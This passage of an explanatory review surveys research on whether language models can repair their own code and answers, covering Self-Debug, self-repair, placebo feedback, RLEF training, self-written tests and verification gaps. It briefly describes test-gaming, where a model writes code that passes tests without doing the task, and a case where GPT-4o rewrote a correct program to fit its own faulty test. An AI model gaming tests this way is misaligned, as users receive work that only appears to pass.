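Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of the loop, Self-Debug, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. They prompted models with worked examples of debugging and allowed up to ten rounds, though most successful repairs took no more than three. On MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems with three tests each, the model saw one test, and the other two stayed hidden for scoring. On TransCoder, a set of 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, the model saw all ten tests for each function.

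The table shows the percentage of correct programs. In the third column of results, the software ran the tests but showed the model only whether its program was right or wrong. Codex was an OpenAI model for programming.

| Tasks | Model | First program | Reviewed without running | Run, verdict only | Run, test results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 69.4 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
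| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| TransCoder | Codex | 80.4 | 83.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| TransCoder | GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 88.8 |

When the models revised their code without running it, Codex made its MBPP programs worse and GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed. Asking the models to explain their programs or trace them line by line helped somewhat, and raised Codex to 66.2% on MBPP. But in all six rows, even the best review without execution scored lower than running the program and telling the model only whether it was correct. Chen and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs when the code wasn't run.

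Telling the model only whether its program was correct produced most of the gain on MBPP, including 6.0 of GPT-4's 7.8 points. Part of that gain comes from giving a second attempt only to programs that need one. On TransCoder, GPT-4 gained 3.6 points from this verdict and another 7.9 from seeing which tests had failed and how. The scoring on TransCoder was more lenient, because the tests that guided the repairs also determined whether a program counted as correct.

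Running a program helped much less when there was no expected output to compare with. Spider, a set of questions that a model answers by writing database queries, came without tests. The software ran each query and showed the model up to two rows of the result, but the model had to judge for itself whether they answered the question. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 73.6%, and Codex's from 81.3% to 84.1%.

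Researchers have largely moved towards outside signals since then. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system that revises its own output bases the critique on an external result, such as that of a program run, a search or a solver.

### Repair or start again?

Repair, like reflection, has to be compared with resampling. Tests also make resampling more effective, because they can identify a single correct program among many new samples. Majority voting can't do this when the correct answer is rare.

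In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones on the same budget. To test repair, a model writes several programs and software runs them on all the tests. If none passes, the model explains each failure and writes one or more repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each make 20 programs, so the fair comparison is with 20 new ones. They measured the chance that at least one program passes every test.

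On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises, interview questions and contest problems, repair raised GPT-4's pass rate to as much as 1.08 times that of fresh programs, a relative gain of 8%. Across all the problems, GPT-3.5 gained only marginally, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs, but its gain reached 34% on the hardest ones. On the easier HumanEval tasks, the largest gains were 10% for Code Llama, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 3% for GPT-3.5, which was already solving nearly all of them. With small budgets, fresh programs were often as good or better.

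Repair worked better for GPT-4 when it was spread across more first programs. With ten first programs and one repair each, its pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times the rate for 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs each, it was 0.97 times the rate for 22 fresh programs. A varied set of first programs is more likely to include one close to correct, whereas ten repairs of a bad program may all keep its approach.

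Olausson and colleagues could not predict well when repair would work better than solving the problem afresh. Easy problems are easier both to repair and to solve afresh, so the two success rates rise together. Counting only the programs generated favours repair slightly, because it leaves out the written explanations. When they counted all the text that the models generated, the overall pattern was the same.

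### A failed test still needs a diagnosis

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but the model must still work out why. In the bus example, the second failure gave only two numbers, and the model had to trace them to a faulty division.

To measure how much this step limits repair, Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 failing programs written by GPT-4. Each program got two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed the tests was 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. The relative difference was largest on the contest problems, where human explanations raised the success rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

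GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human explanations in 7 of 80. The people also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations included more than a single line of code, so the model wasn't just copying a finished repair. But the explanations may have helped partly by solving the problem, since an explanation can suggest a different algorithm. The same may be true when a stronger model explains a weaker one's failures. At every budget, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 both did better with a stronger model's explanations than they did with their own explanations or by writing fresh programs.

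A critic model can miss the fault in a program even when it is given a failing case. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that was to count the different three-digit even numbers that a given set of digits can form. For the digits 0, 2 and 2 the answer is two (202 and 220), but the program also counted 022. The failing case showed that the total was wrong. The critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote a long discussion that never singled out the leading zero, and the repair failed. A different critic, trained to list the program's requirements and check the code against each one, identified the broken rule.

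On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, the coding model solved 20.6% of the tasks alone, 36.6% with the Reflexion method and 39.4% with the requirement-listing critic. The critic's lead over Reflexion is small, and Zhang and colleagues had trained their critic on earlier LiveCodeBench problems, so the list of requirements may not explain all of it.

Diagnosis also matters for newer coding agents, which are models that read and edit a software project's files and run commands in it. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, an agent with separate steps for reasoning through the code. Using the model MiniMax-M3, it solved 68% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench-Pro, a test built from real software projects. When the researchers removed the reasoning steps but still let the agent write and run tests, it solved 53%, the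 same as a much simpler agent. The score rose with each stage of reasoning they restored. The largest gain, 7 points, came from having the model think through inputs and expected outputs before writing its tests.

### Placebo feedback

Execution feedback usually reaches the model along with the failed program and an instruction to try again. Any of these, or the extra length of the prompt, could affect the result. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separated these effects with a design borrowed from drug trials. One group of prompts carried a placebo, a list of generic bullet points in place of the facts about the failure.

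The experiment used three small models and 290 failures. Each failure was a Python task for which one model had written eight programs, none of which passed the public tests. The model then got four more attempts under each condition, and succeeded if at least one passed both the public tests and a hidden set. The facts were up to six failed tests, each with its input and required output.

| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
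|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh start) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts about the failure | 26 |
| Facts about the failure only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Facts from running the code helped the model more than placebo text of the same shape. When both prompts included the failed program, the model fixed 22 failures only with the facts and 7 only with the placebo, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the model did worse when shown a failed program without any facts than when it started fresh, and adding the facts only made up for that loss.

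The harm came from either the failed program itself or the length it added to the prompt, and İşcan could not separate the two. The instruction to write a corrected, different solution did not cause it, since the model solved 23 previously failed problems in an extra condition where it received that instruction without seeing any code. The old program may do harm by drawing the model back towards the same approach, much as a visible first answer held Gemma to its choice of letter.

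The two best conditions each resolved 26 failures, but only six were the same. Success was rare in every condition, so two batches of fresh starts could also differ a good deal in which failures they resolved. The small overlap therefore may not mean that repair suits some failures and fresh starts suit others.

After seeing the results, İşcan divided the failures by how many public tests the best earlier program had passed. The program with facts beat fresh starts by ten where it had passed at least a third of the tests, but fresh starts won by eight where it had passed none. Later experiments on nearly correct programs did not confirm this pattern, though it is plausible that only such programs are worth repairing. Neither showing a model its nearly correct program nor showing it a record of that program's run did better than a placebo.

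These models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, so they may lack the skill to use facts that would help a larger model. In a second sample of 60 failures, the comparison with the placebo reversed: one success occurred only with the facts and three only with the placebo. Four cases are too few to overturn the main result, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment on new tasks.

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) next tested whether a model could benefit from patterns learned from past errors. On 40 hard tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 10 with the learned patterns in its prompt and 12 with a placebo of the same form. It solved 8 after fine-tuning on the errors, 10 after training on errors paired with the wrong tasks, and 8 with no training. Differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance, and the scoring used only public tests. The study found no advantage from the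 content of past errors, though with so few tasks it could have missed a modest one.

### Training a model to use test results

A model may not act on useful feedback. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that, without further training, Llama 3.1 models often resubmitted the same program after seeing its errors. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, to teach two of these models to respond to test results.

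The training problems came from CodeContests, a set of programming-competition tasks. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it received the results of the public tests, usually one per problem, but the reward also depended on private tests. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every test and −1 if it didn't, with a penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code. Because the private tests stayed hidden, the model could not earn the reward by copying expected outputs into its program.

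The table compares three independent programs with up to three successive attempts, as percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Independent programs | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, no added training | 25.3 | 24.3 |

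Before training, feedback helped about as much as starting over, which agrees with Olausson and colleagues' results. After training, it helped much more. One of the trained 70B model's solutions shows what it had learned to do. The problem asks for the largest remainder from dividing one whole number in a range by another. For the range from 8 to 26, the first program printed 13, but the answer is 12. The second program checked every possible divisor and ran out of time. The third used a short formula and passed. The two failures revealed different kinds of fault, and a review of the code alone might have missed the slowness.

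To check that the trained models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it during testing with results from an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, but their chance of finding at least one correct program in ten tries fell only slightly. This suggests that they still varied their attempts but no longer tailored them to the fault.

The random feedback appeared only at test time, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from training on it. In a separate run that comes closer to testing this, the researchers trained the 8B model with no test results between attempts, and it solved 10.9% of the problems instead of 16.0%. That version also no longer stopped as soon as an attempt passed, so the missing information may not explain the whole difference.

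### Coding agents that cannot run tests

Current coding agents routinely run tests. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents' work. They then had three agents try to fix 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of reported faults in open-source Python projects, and compared unlimited test runs with none.

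| Agent and model | Fixed without running tests | Fixed with test runs | Fixed only without | Fixed only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 | 131 | 11 | 15 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 147 | 148 | 5 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

For the two commercial agents, running tests added an average of 1.25 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. It also roughly doubled the time Claude Code took and more than doubled the text it processed. With OpenCode, test output took up much of the model's limited context, and the agent fixed the most bugs, 31, when told to budget for a single run.

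Claude Code ran a few tests despite the instruction not to, but this doesn't explain the result. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands on 100 of the bugs, it fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run them freely. But the samples are too small to rule out that running tests helps by several percentage points. They could establish that the two conditions were equivalent to within five points in only one of their six comparisons.

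The researchers expected execution might help more with complicated bugs, but found no such pattern. On the 13 bugs in one set whose official fix changed four or more places, Claude Code fixed six without test runs and three with them. The commercial agents usually found the right file just by reading the code. In more than half of all cases they made only one edit, and if that edit was already correct, a test could only confirm it.

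This seems to contradict the Self-Debug results, where running the code raised even GPT-4's score by several points. Stronger models leave fewer bugs for a test to reveal, which may explain part of the difference. The source of the tests probably matters more. Chen and colleagues gave the model tests that came with the task and were known to be correct, while the agents had to choose or write their own tests, and their fixes were judged on a separate set.

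Lin and colleagues report that, among the bugs the commercial agents failed to fix in both conditions, 81% of Claude Code's incorrect patches and all of Codex's had passed at least one of the agent's own test runs before the agent submitted them. The counts behind these percentages don't match the study's other totals, so the exact shares are uncertain.

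## What happens when the model must write its own tests?

A test compares the output a program returns with the output it should return. When a task comes without tests, the model can write its own by choosing inputs and working out the expected outputs from the task description. Running the program then provides external feedback, but the expected outputs come from the same unaided reasoning that fails in intrinsic self-correction. A failed test shows only that the program's output differs from the model's prediction, and either one could be wrong.

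Self-written tests help to separate two explanations for why models can repair code. They should work almost as well as tests supplied with the task if repair depends mainly on running the program, but much worse if it depends on having a reliable check.

### The same repair loop with different tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models repair their code using either oracle tests or tests the models wrote themselves. With oracle tests, pass rates rose over successive rounds of repair. For the self-written tests, each model wrote ten per problem. If its program passed all ten, the loop stopped. If not, the model had up to two rounds to repair it. The model saw either a bare verdict that the program was wrong or the failing test's input, expected output, and actual output or error message.

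The first prompt contained all the task information in the later prompts, so a weak first prompt can't explain the results. The table shows the percentage of correct programs after two rounds. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more hidden tests for scoring to two familiar problem sets, and the LiveCodeBench sample contained 450 contest problems. The last column shows results when the model saw the values of the program's variables while the program ran, but no verdict or expected output.

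| Problems | Model | First program | Verdict only | Full details | Variable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| HumanEval+ | Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4o | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| MBPP+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
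| MBPP+ | Llama 3 70B | 71.2 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.6 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

With full details, ten of the twelve scores fell. Claude's drop on HumanEval+ is a net loss of 16 correct programs out of 164. Full details never led to a higher score than the bare verdict, but in the original Self-Debug experiment, which used supplied tests, details of the failure helped every model. A wrong expected output probably does extra harm because it gives the model a definite target, much as a user who names a wrong answer sways a model more than a user who only objects.

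Repair after running a program does not usually cause such losses. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared Self-Debug with Self-Refine, in which the model critiques its own work, on seven models and three sets of Python problems. Both methods started from the same first program. One round of Self-Debug raised the score in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and problem set and lowered it in none, while Self-Refine lowered it in 16. If the tests came with the tasks, as in the original Self-Debug, the difference between these results and those of Chen and colleagues lies mainly in who wrote the expected outputs.

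### How often is a failed test a false alarm?

To check the tests the models wrote for HumanEval, Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's reference solutions on the same inputs. GPT-4o chose valid inputs 97.6% of the time and predicted the right output 89.8% of the time. But one wrong output makes a suite of ten tests faulty, and only 59.1% of GPT-4o's suites had no wrong outputs. If the errors had fallen at random, only about 34% of suites would have been error-free, so the errors must cluster on certain problems. Claude's tests were about as good as GPT-4o's, while Qwen wrote error-free suites for only 44.5% of the problems.

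GPT-4o's error rates are enough to estimate how many correct programs its own tests should fail. Of its 164 programs, 144 were correct, and 67 of its 164 test suites contained a wrong output. If the faulty suites are spread evenly across the problems, a faulty suite always fails a correct program, and every wrong program fails, then the tests would fail 144 × 67/164 ≈ 59 correct programs and all 20 wrong ones. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report are close to this estimate. They correspond to 55 correct programs and 16 wrong ones, so more than three-quarters of the programs that failed needed no repair.

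The other four wrong programs passed. This can happen when the model misreads a task the same way twice. In the bus example from the previous section, a model that wrongly divides by the number of departures in its program might do the same when working out the expected output. It would expect 10, the program would return 10, and the test would pass.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how many programs are wrong to begin with. Under the same assumptions:

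share of alarms that are true = share of wrong programs ÷ (share of wrong programs + share of right programs × share of faulty suites)

For GPT-4o on HumanEval, this gives 0.122 ÷ (0.122 + 0.878 × 0.409) ≈ 25%. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, only 6% of its programs were right, so about 97% of alarms would be true if the same share of test suites were faulty. The measured outcomes for GPT-4o's first programs, as percentages of all problems in each set, show the same shift.

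| Problems | Right, passed | Right, failed (false alarm) | Wrong, failed (true alarm) | Wrong, passed | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 77% |
| MBPP | 52.4 | 24.9 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 62% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 32.7 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 5.1 | 28.0 | 64.6 | 2.3 | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0.0 | 6.0 | 91.4 | 2.6 | 6% |

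The paper's plotted figures show that true alarms outnumber false ones on the medium and hard problems. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it evidently swaps the two labels, because the explanation that follows it agrees with the figures.

This shift helps to explain why GPT-4o gained from the bare verdict on medium problems, where its score rose from 33.1% to 41.1% in one round. But the tests were no better there. They failed about 85% of GPT-4o's correct programs on medium problems and all of them on hard ones. A suite that fails nearly every program will be right about most of the incorrect ones. On hard problems, the verdict therefore gave GPT-4o almost no information beyond the low success rate. The study did not compare repair with writing a fresh program, so some of the gain on medium problems may have come simply from having a second attempt.

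Repair may not improve a model's score even when most of the programs that fail its tests are wrong. On the hard problems, about 83% of Claude's first programs were wrong and failed its tests, but every correct one failed too. After two rounds of repair with full test details, Claude's score fell from 16.4% to 8.6%.

Writing more tests did not help GPT-4o either. With 20 tests per problem instead of 10, the share of error-free test suites on HumanEval fell from 59.1% to 48.2%, partly because the extra tests covered more difficult cases. After one round with full details, GPT-4o scored 83.5% with 20 tests and 84.1% with 10.

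### Seeing the program run

An example from HumanEval shows how a wrong test can lead a model to break a correct program. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the answer is 4, because the final 1 is smaller than the 2 before it. GPT-4o's program searched from the end of the list and correctly returned 4, but the test GPT-4o had written listed 1 as the right answer. When given the failed test, GPT-4o reinterpreted the task as asking for the first such position and rewrote the program to search from the start. The instruction had explicitly allowed it to repeat the old program if it found no bug.

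The new program was wrong, but it would now pass the faulty test. In a loop that stops after a pass, nothing would prompt the model to restore the original.

Chen and colleagues then tried showing the models how the program ran instead of whether it passed. Their software divided the program into short blocks and recorded the variables before and after each one. The models had to explain each block and judge whether it was correct. For the list above, the record showed the program starting its search at position 4, comparing 1 with 2, and returning 4. GPT-4o checked these steps against the task description and kept its program.

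This method still uses an input that the model chose, but it leaves out the expected output, which is the less reliable half of the test. The model instead gets a record of what the program did with that input. It doesn't have to trace the code itself, which would risk losing track of a variable, and a wrong expected output can't mislead it. It must still decide whether the program's behaviour fits the task.

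After two rounds of feedback with variable values, scores rose in nine of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, and every model's average across the three sets was higher than with the verdict or the full details. Most of that advantage came from avoiding damage. The three gains on HumanEval+ were one program each. The clearest improvement was GPT-4o's on MBPP+, from 76.5% to 79.1%, or about ten programs. Claude finished below its starting score on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and GPT-4o did better on LiveCodeBench with the bare verdict. Variable values are therefore safer feedback than a doubtful verdict, but they can't replace a correct one.

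### Reflexion on code

The best-known early result with self-written tests is Reflexion's gain of about 11 points on HumanEval. GPT-4 wrote the tests, and the software discarded any that weren't valid code and kept up to six of the rest as the suite.

The same method lowered the score on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference between the MBPP and HumanEval results to false passes. Among programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop stops when a program passes, so it did not repair those programs any further.

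False passes can explain why a score doesn't rise, but they can't by themselves explain why it fell, because a wrong first program that passes was already wrong. For the score to fall, the loop must also have broken correct programs, or the baseline must have come from a different set of first programs, more of which happened to be correct. They also found that among the programs that failed GPT-4's tests, 59% were correct on MBPP, compared with 40% on HumanEval, which suggests how the loop could have broken correct programs. GPT-4 may even have created some false passes by rewriting correct programs to satisfy faulty tests, as GPT-4o did with the list.

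Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the written reflections, one at a time, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust.

| Method | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| First program | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, GPT-4 had no signal to stop, so it kept editing programs that were already right. With tests but no written reflection, it made no net progress. The differences are only four programs in either direction, but they fit the pattern in the Self-Debug results, where reviewing code without running it helped little.

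According to Chen and colleagues, Reflexion used self-written tests as feedback but hidden oracle tests to decide which programs to repair. That would be a serious flaw, because it would protect every correct program from revision, as an oracle label does in a reasoning experiment. But Shinn and colleagues describe a loop that uses the model's own tests to select programs for repair, and they discuss wrong programs that escape repair because they pass those tests. The score also fell on MBPP and in the Rust experiment without tests, which could not have happened if hidden tests had protected the correct programs, unless the first programs differed from those in the baseline. These results make the claim doubtful but don't refute it, because the released software could still differ from the published description.

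### Better expected outputs

If wrong expected outputs cause the damage, correcting them should make repair more effective. *Nexus* (2025) tested this with a system in which several model-based agents work out the expected outputs with help from running code. GPT-4.1 Mini had one attempt to repair each faulty HumanEval program. Afterwards, 28.4% of the programs were correct when a model had written the expected outputs directly, compared with 69.3% when the new system had produced them. The same model did the repairs in both cases, so this is good evidence that poor tests had been limiting its repairs. But all the programs started out wrong, so the experiment could not count correct programs that the model would have broken in response to false alarms.

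*Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) filtered out model-written tests that were likely to be invalid. Reflexion wrote more correct programs when a larger share of its tests were valid. Filtering can also discard useful tests, so the remaining suite may cover less of the task.

Newer systems still write faulty tests. *TestPrism* (2026) sampled 50 failed attempts at writing tests from each set-up it compared. Some tests ran the right part of the program but missed the combination of inputs that would reveal the fault. In the largest group, the tests reached the relevant behaviour but checked it incorrectly. Others broke before they could check anything. One suite accidentally passed an extra argument to a function, so even the correct program failed.

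Running the tests on a single correct program exposes any that reject correct behaviour, but not those that accept almost anything. The researchers therefore also ran the tests on additional wrong programs, which showed that some suites with no apparent fault had missed errors.

### When supplied tests are too weak

Tests that come with a task usually have correct expected outputs, but they check only some cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 audit of one coding agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. The auditors found that 31.08% had passed only because the tests were weak. In another 32.67%, the material given to the agent had leaked the solution. After they removed the flawed cases, the agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. A weak agent's successes are likely to include a high share of doubtful ones, so these proportions may not apply to stronger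 agents.

The problem is smaller where people design tests to catch wrong programs, as contest organisers do. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts reviewed 216 repaired LiveCodeBench programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected four (1.85%). The benchmark's report also gives a false-pass rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 LiveCodeBench programs that models had written from scratch. A repair starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for errors that the tests miss.

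A model can also write code that passes the test without doing the task, which is known as test-gaming. In the bus example, it could return 15 without calculating any gaps. GPT-4o's revision of the list program was a milder case, because the model changed its reading of the task to fit the test and probably did so in good faith, but the effect on the user is the same. Hidden tests offer some protection, as they did when Gehring and colleagues trained models to use feedback. A model that writes its own tests lacks this protection and can pass by making the tests easier instead of improving the program.

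## What makes an answer checkable by the model that wrote it?

A model can run tests it wrote as easily as tests it was given, but its own tests guide repairs much less reliably. Running the code therefore can't fully explain why models repair programs better than arguments. The difference may depend on how trustworthy the check is. If so, a model should be able to fix reasoning that it or a tool can check, and it should struggle to fix code that nobody can check.

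### The argument from information

Tao and colleagues found that their models did not reliably improve when they reviewed their own answers. They argue that a model revising unaided has only the question and its earlier answer. Because it produced that answer from the question, the answer adds no new evidence about the truth. They predict that self-review can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer, but that a signal from outside might.

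Uncertainty has a standard measure, entropy, written H. If Y is the right answer, X the question and A the model's first answer, the claim is:

H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X)

If A depends only on the question, the model's fixed parameters and random sampling, then someone who already has the question and all the information in the model is just as uncertain about Y after reading A as before.

But the equation describes an ideal reasoner, who has already drawn every conclusion the question allows. Suppose a model has to split 8,051 into two factors and answers 87 × 93. Multiplying them gives 8,091, so the answer is wrong. The multiplication exposed the error using only the question and the answer. The argument applies only to evidence, so a model that reviews its work may still have useful computation to do.

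Taken strictly, the argument would also rule out much of the benefit of running code. When a task includes its tests, a perfect reasoner could predict the program's output from text the model already has. The interpreter helps because it does the computation reliably. A search result, by contrast, can add a fact that the model could not have worked out.

Tao and colleagues' measurements also don't show that a lack of information keeps models from improving their answers. They ran each model ten times and calculated the gain from a second look as log₂(p₂ ÷ p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers before and after. A model that went from five right answers in ten to eight would gain 0.68 bits, and it could do so just by calculating more carefully. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure restates accuracy and is not separate evidence. The gains near zero therefore show only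 that the models did not improve. The people in the same experiment also received no outside information about their answers, and they did improve.

The tasks also gave the models little to check. To review its choice of which of four explanations best supports an answer, or which score a film reviewer gave, a model has to do the task again. Self-review is more likely to work when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

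### Measuring the gap between solving and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether a model's judgment of its own answers contains anything useful. They drew 128 answers to each question, had the same model judge each one, and discarded those it judged poorly. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

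Suppose 64 of the 128 answers are right, and the model keeps 60, of which 45 are right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, a gap of 25 points. Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. Here that is 25 ÷ 50, or 50%. Both figures measure how well a model selects among its answers, and a model that selects well may still revise badly.

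On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one, while larger models could usually pick out their better answers. With the more stable checking methods, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. The gap shrank when a stronger model had written the answers, presumably because its errors were harder to spot. The models also scored their own answers generously, most often giving them ten out of ten.

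Factual questions showed almost no gap. Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2 model answered 3,610 short factual questions from the Natural Questions set, and each gained less than one percentage point from discarding answers. The largest was right 41.5% of the time, so it had many wrong answers to discard. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a fact draws on the same knowledge as producing it.

Their sudoku results suggest that a simple check helps only a model that can carry it out. The puzzles had a four-by-four grid, so a checker only had to make sure that no number repeated in a row, column or block. The largest Qwen2 model got 8.8% of its attempts right, compared with 25.8% of the attempts it kept after checking. The three smaller models gained nothing from checking. A lack of right answers can't fully explain this, because the 7B model produced an average of between two and three among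 its 128 attempts at each puzzle but could not tell which ones they were.

### Where unaided revision works

Stav and colleagues tested revision itself on a problem with an even larger gap in difficulty between solving and checking. Logical satisfiability, or SAT, asks for a combination of true and false values that meets every condition in a list. For example, a dinner party might have three conditions: Ann comes or Ben stays away; Ben or Cara comes; Ann or Cara stays away. If all three guests come, the last condition fails. If Ann and Ben come and Cara stays away, all three conditions hold. With many guests, finding a combination that works can take an enormous search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

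Five models solved 234 such problems and then reviewed their solutions without outside help. The table gives percentages of all questions, so the last two columns are not harmful-flip rates. The final column shows each model's worst result on the other question sets with a single right answer.

| Model | First answer right | Revised answer right | Right answers spoiled | Most spoiled on another set |
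|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 2.1 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Stav and colleagues calculate that revision removed an average of about 66% of the initial errors. It also did little damage. Mistral changed about 6% of its right answers on SAT to wrong ones, while Haiku did so with about 38% on its worst set, the multiple-choice reasoning questions. We would expect this pattern if the models were checking their solutions and changing mainly the ones that failed.

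The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. First, Stav and colleagues ran no baseline that used the same amount of compute, such as voting or a second fresh attempt. Voting suits SAT poorly because a problem can have many correct solutions, but a fresh attempt would have been a fair comparison. Second, they told the model to check the conditions one by one in the review request, but in the first request they told it only to satisfy them all. Including that procedure in the first request might have produced some of the gain without a second pass.

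GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 kinds of reasoning task from BBEH for how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from revision rose with both scores. Its rank correlation was 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly and 0 that they had no relation. Movie recommendations scored low on both and lost 4.3 points on average, while counting objects scored high on verifiability and gained 10.1.

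The correlation is suggestive but has weaknesses. Two models supplied the verifiability scores, so the scores may partly reflect what models find easy. Their scores largely agreed, but the two models could share the same biases. The correlation was also statistically significant for only three of the five models taken separately, and the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, which scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability. In these puzzles, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A completed grid is easy to check against the clues, but a single name or number is not. How easy an answer is to check can therefore depend as much on its form as on its subject.

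Revision can still help on a task without a checkable answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, and no rule determines whether the clue is good. Four of the five models scored slightly better after revising their clues, but Haiku replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns and scored worse.

### Easy checks that GPT-4 failed

Earlier experiments had produced much worse results on tasks that are just as easy to check. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 colour graphs, giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points matched. GPT-4 was no better at checking a colouring than at producing one. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-Critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 approved many faulty plans.

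A later, larger study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. One kind was graph colouring. In Game of 24, the solver has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions, such as "succumb".

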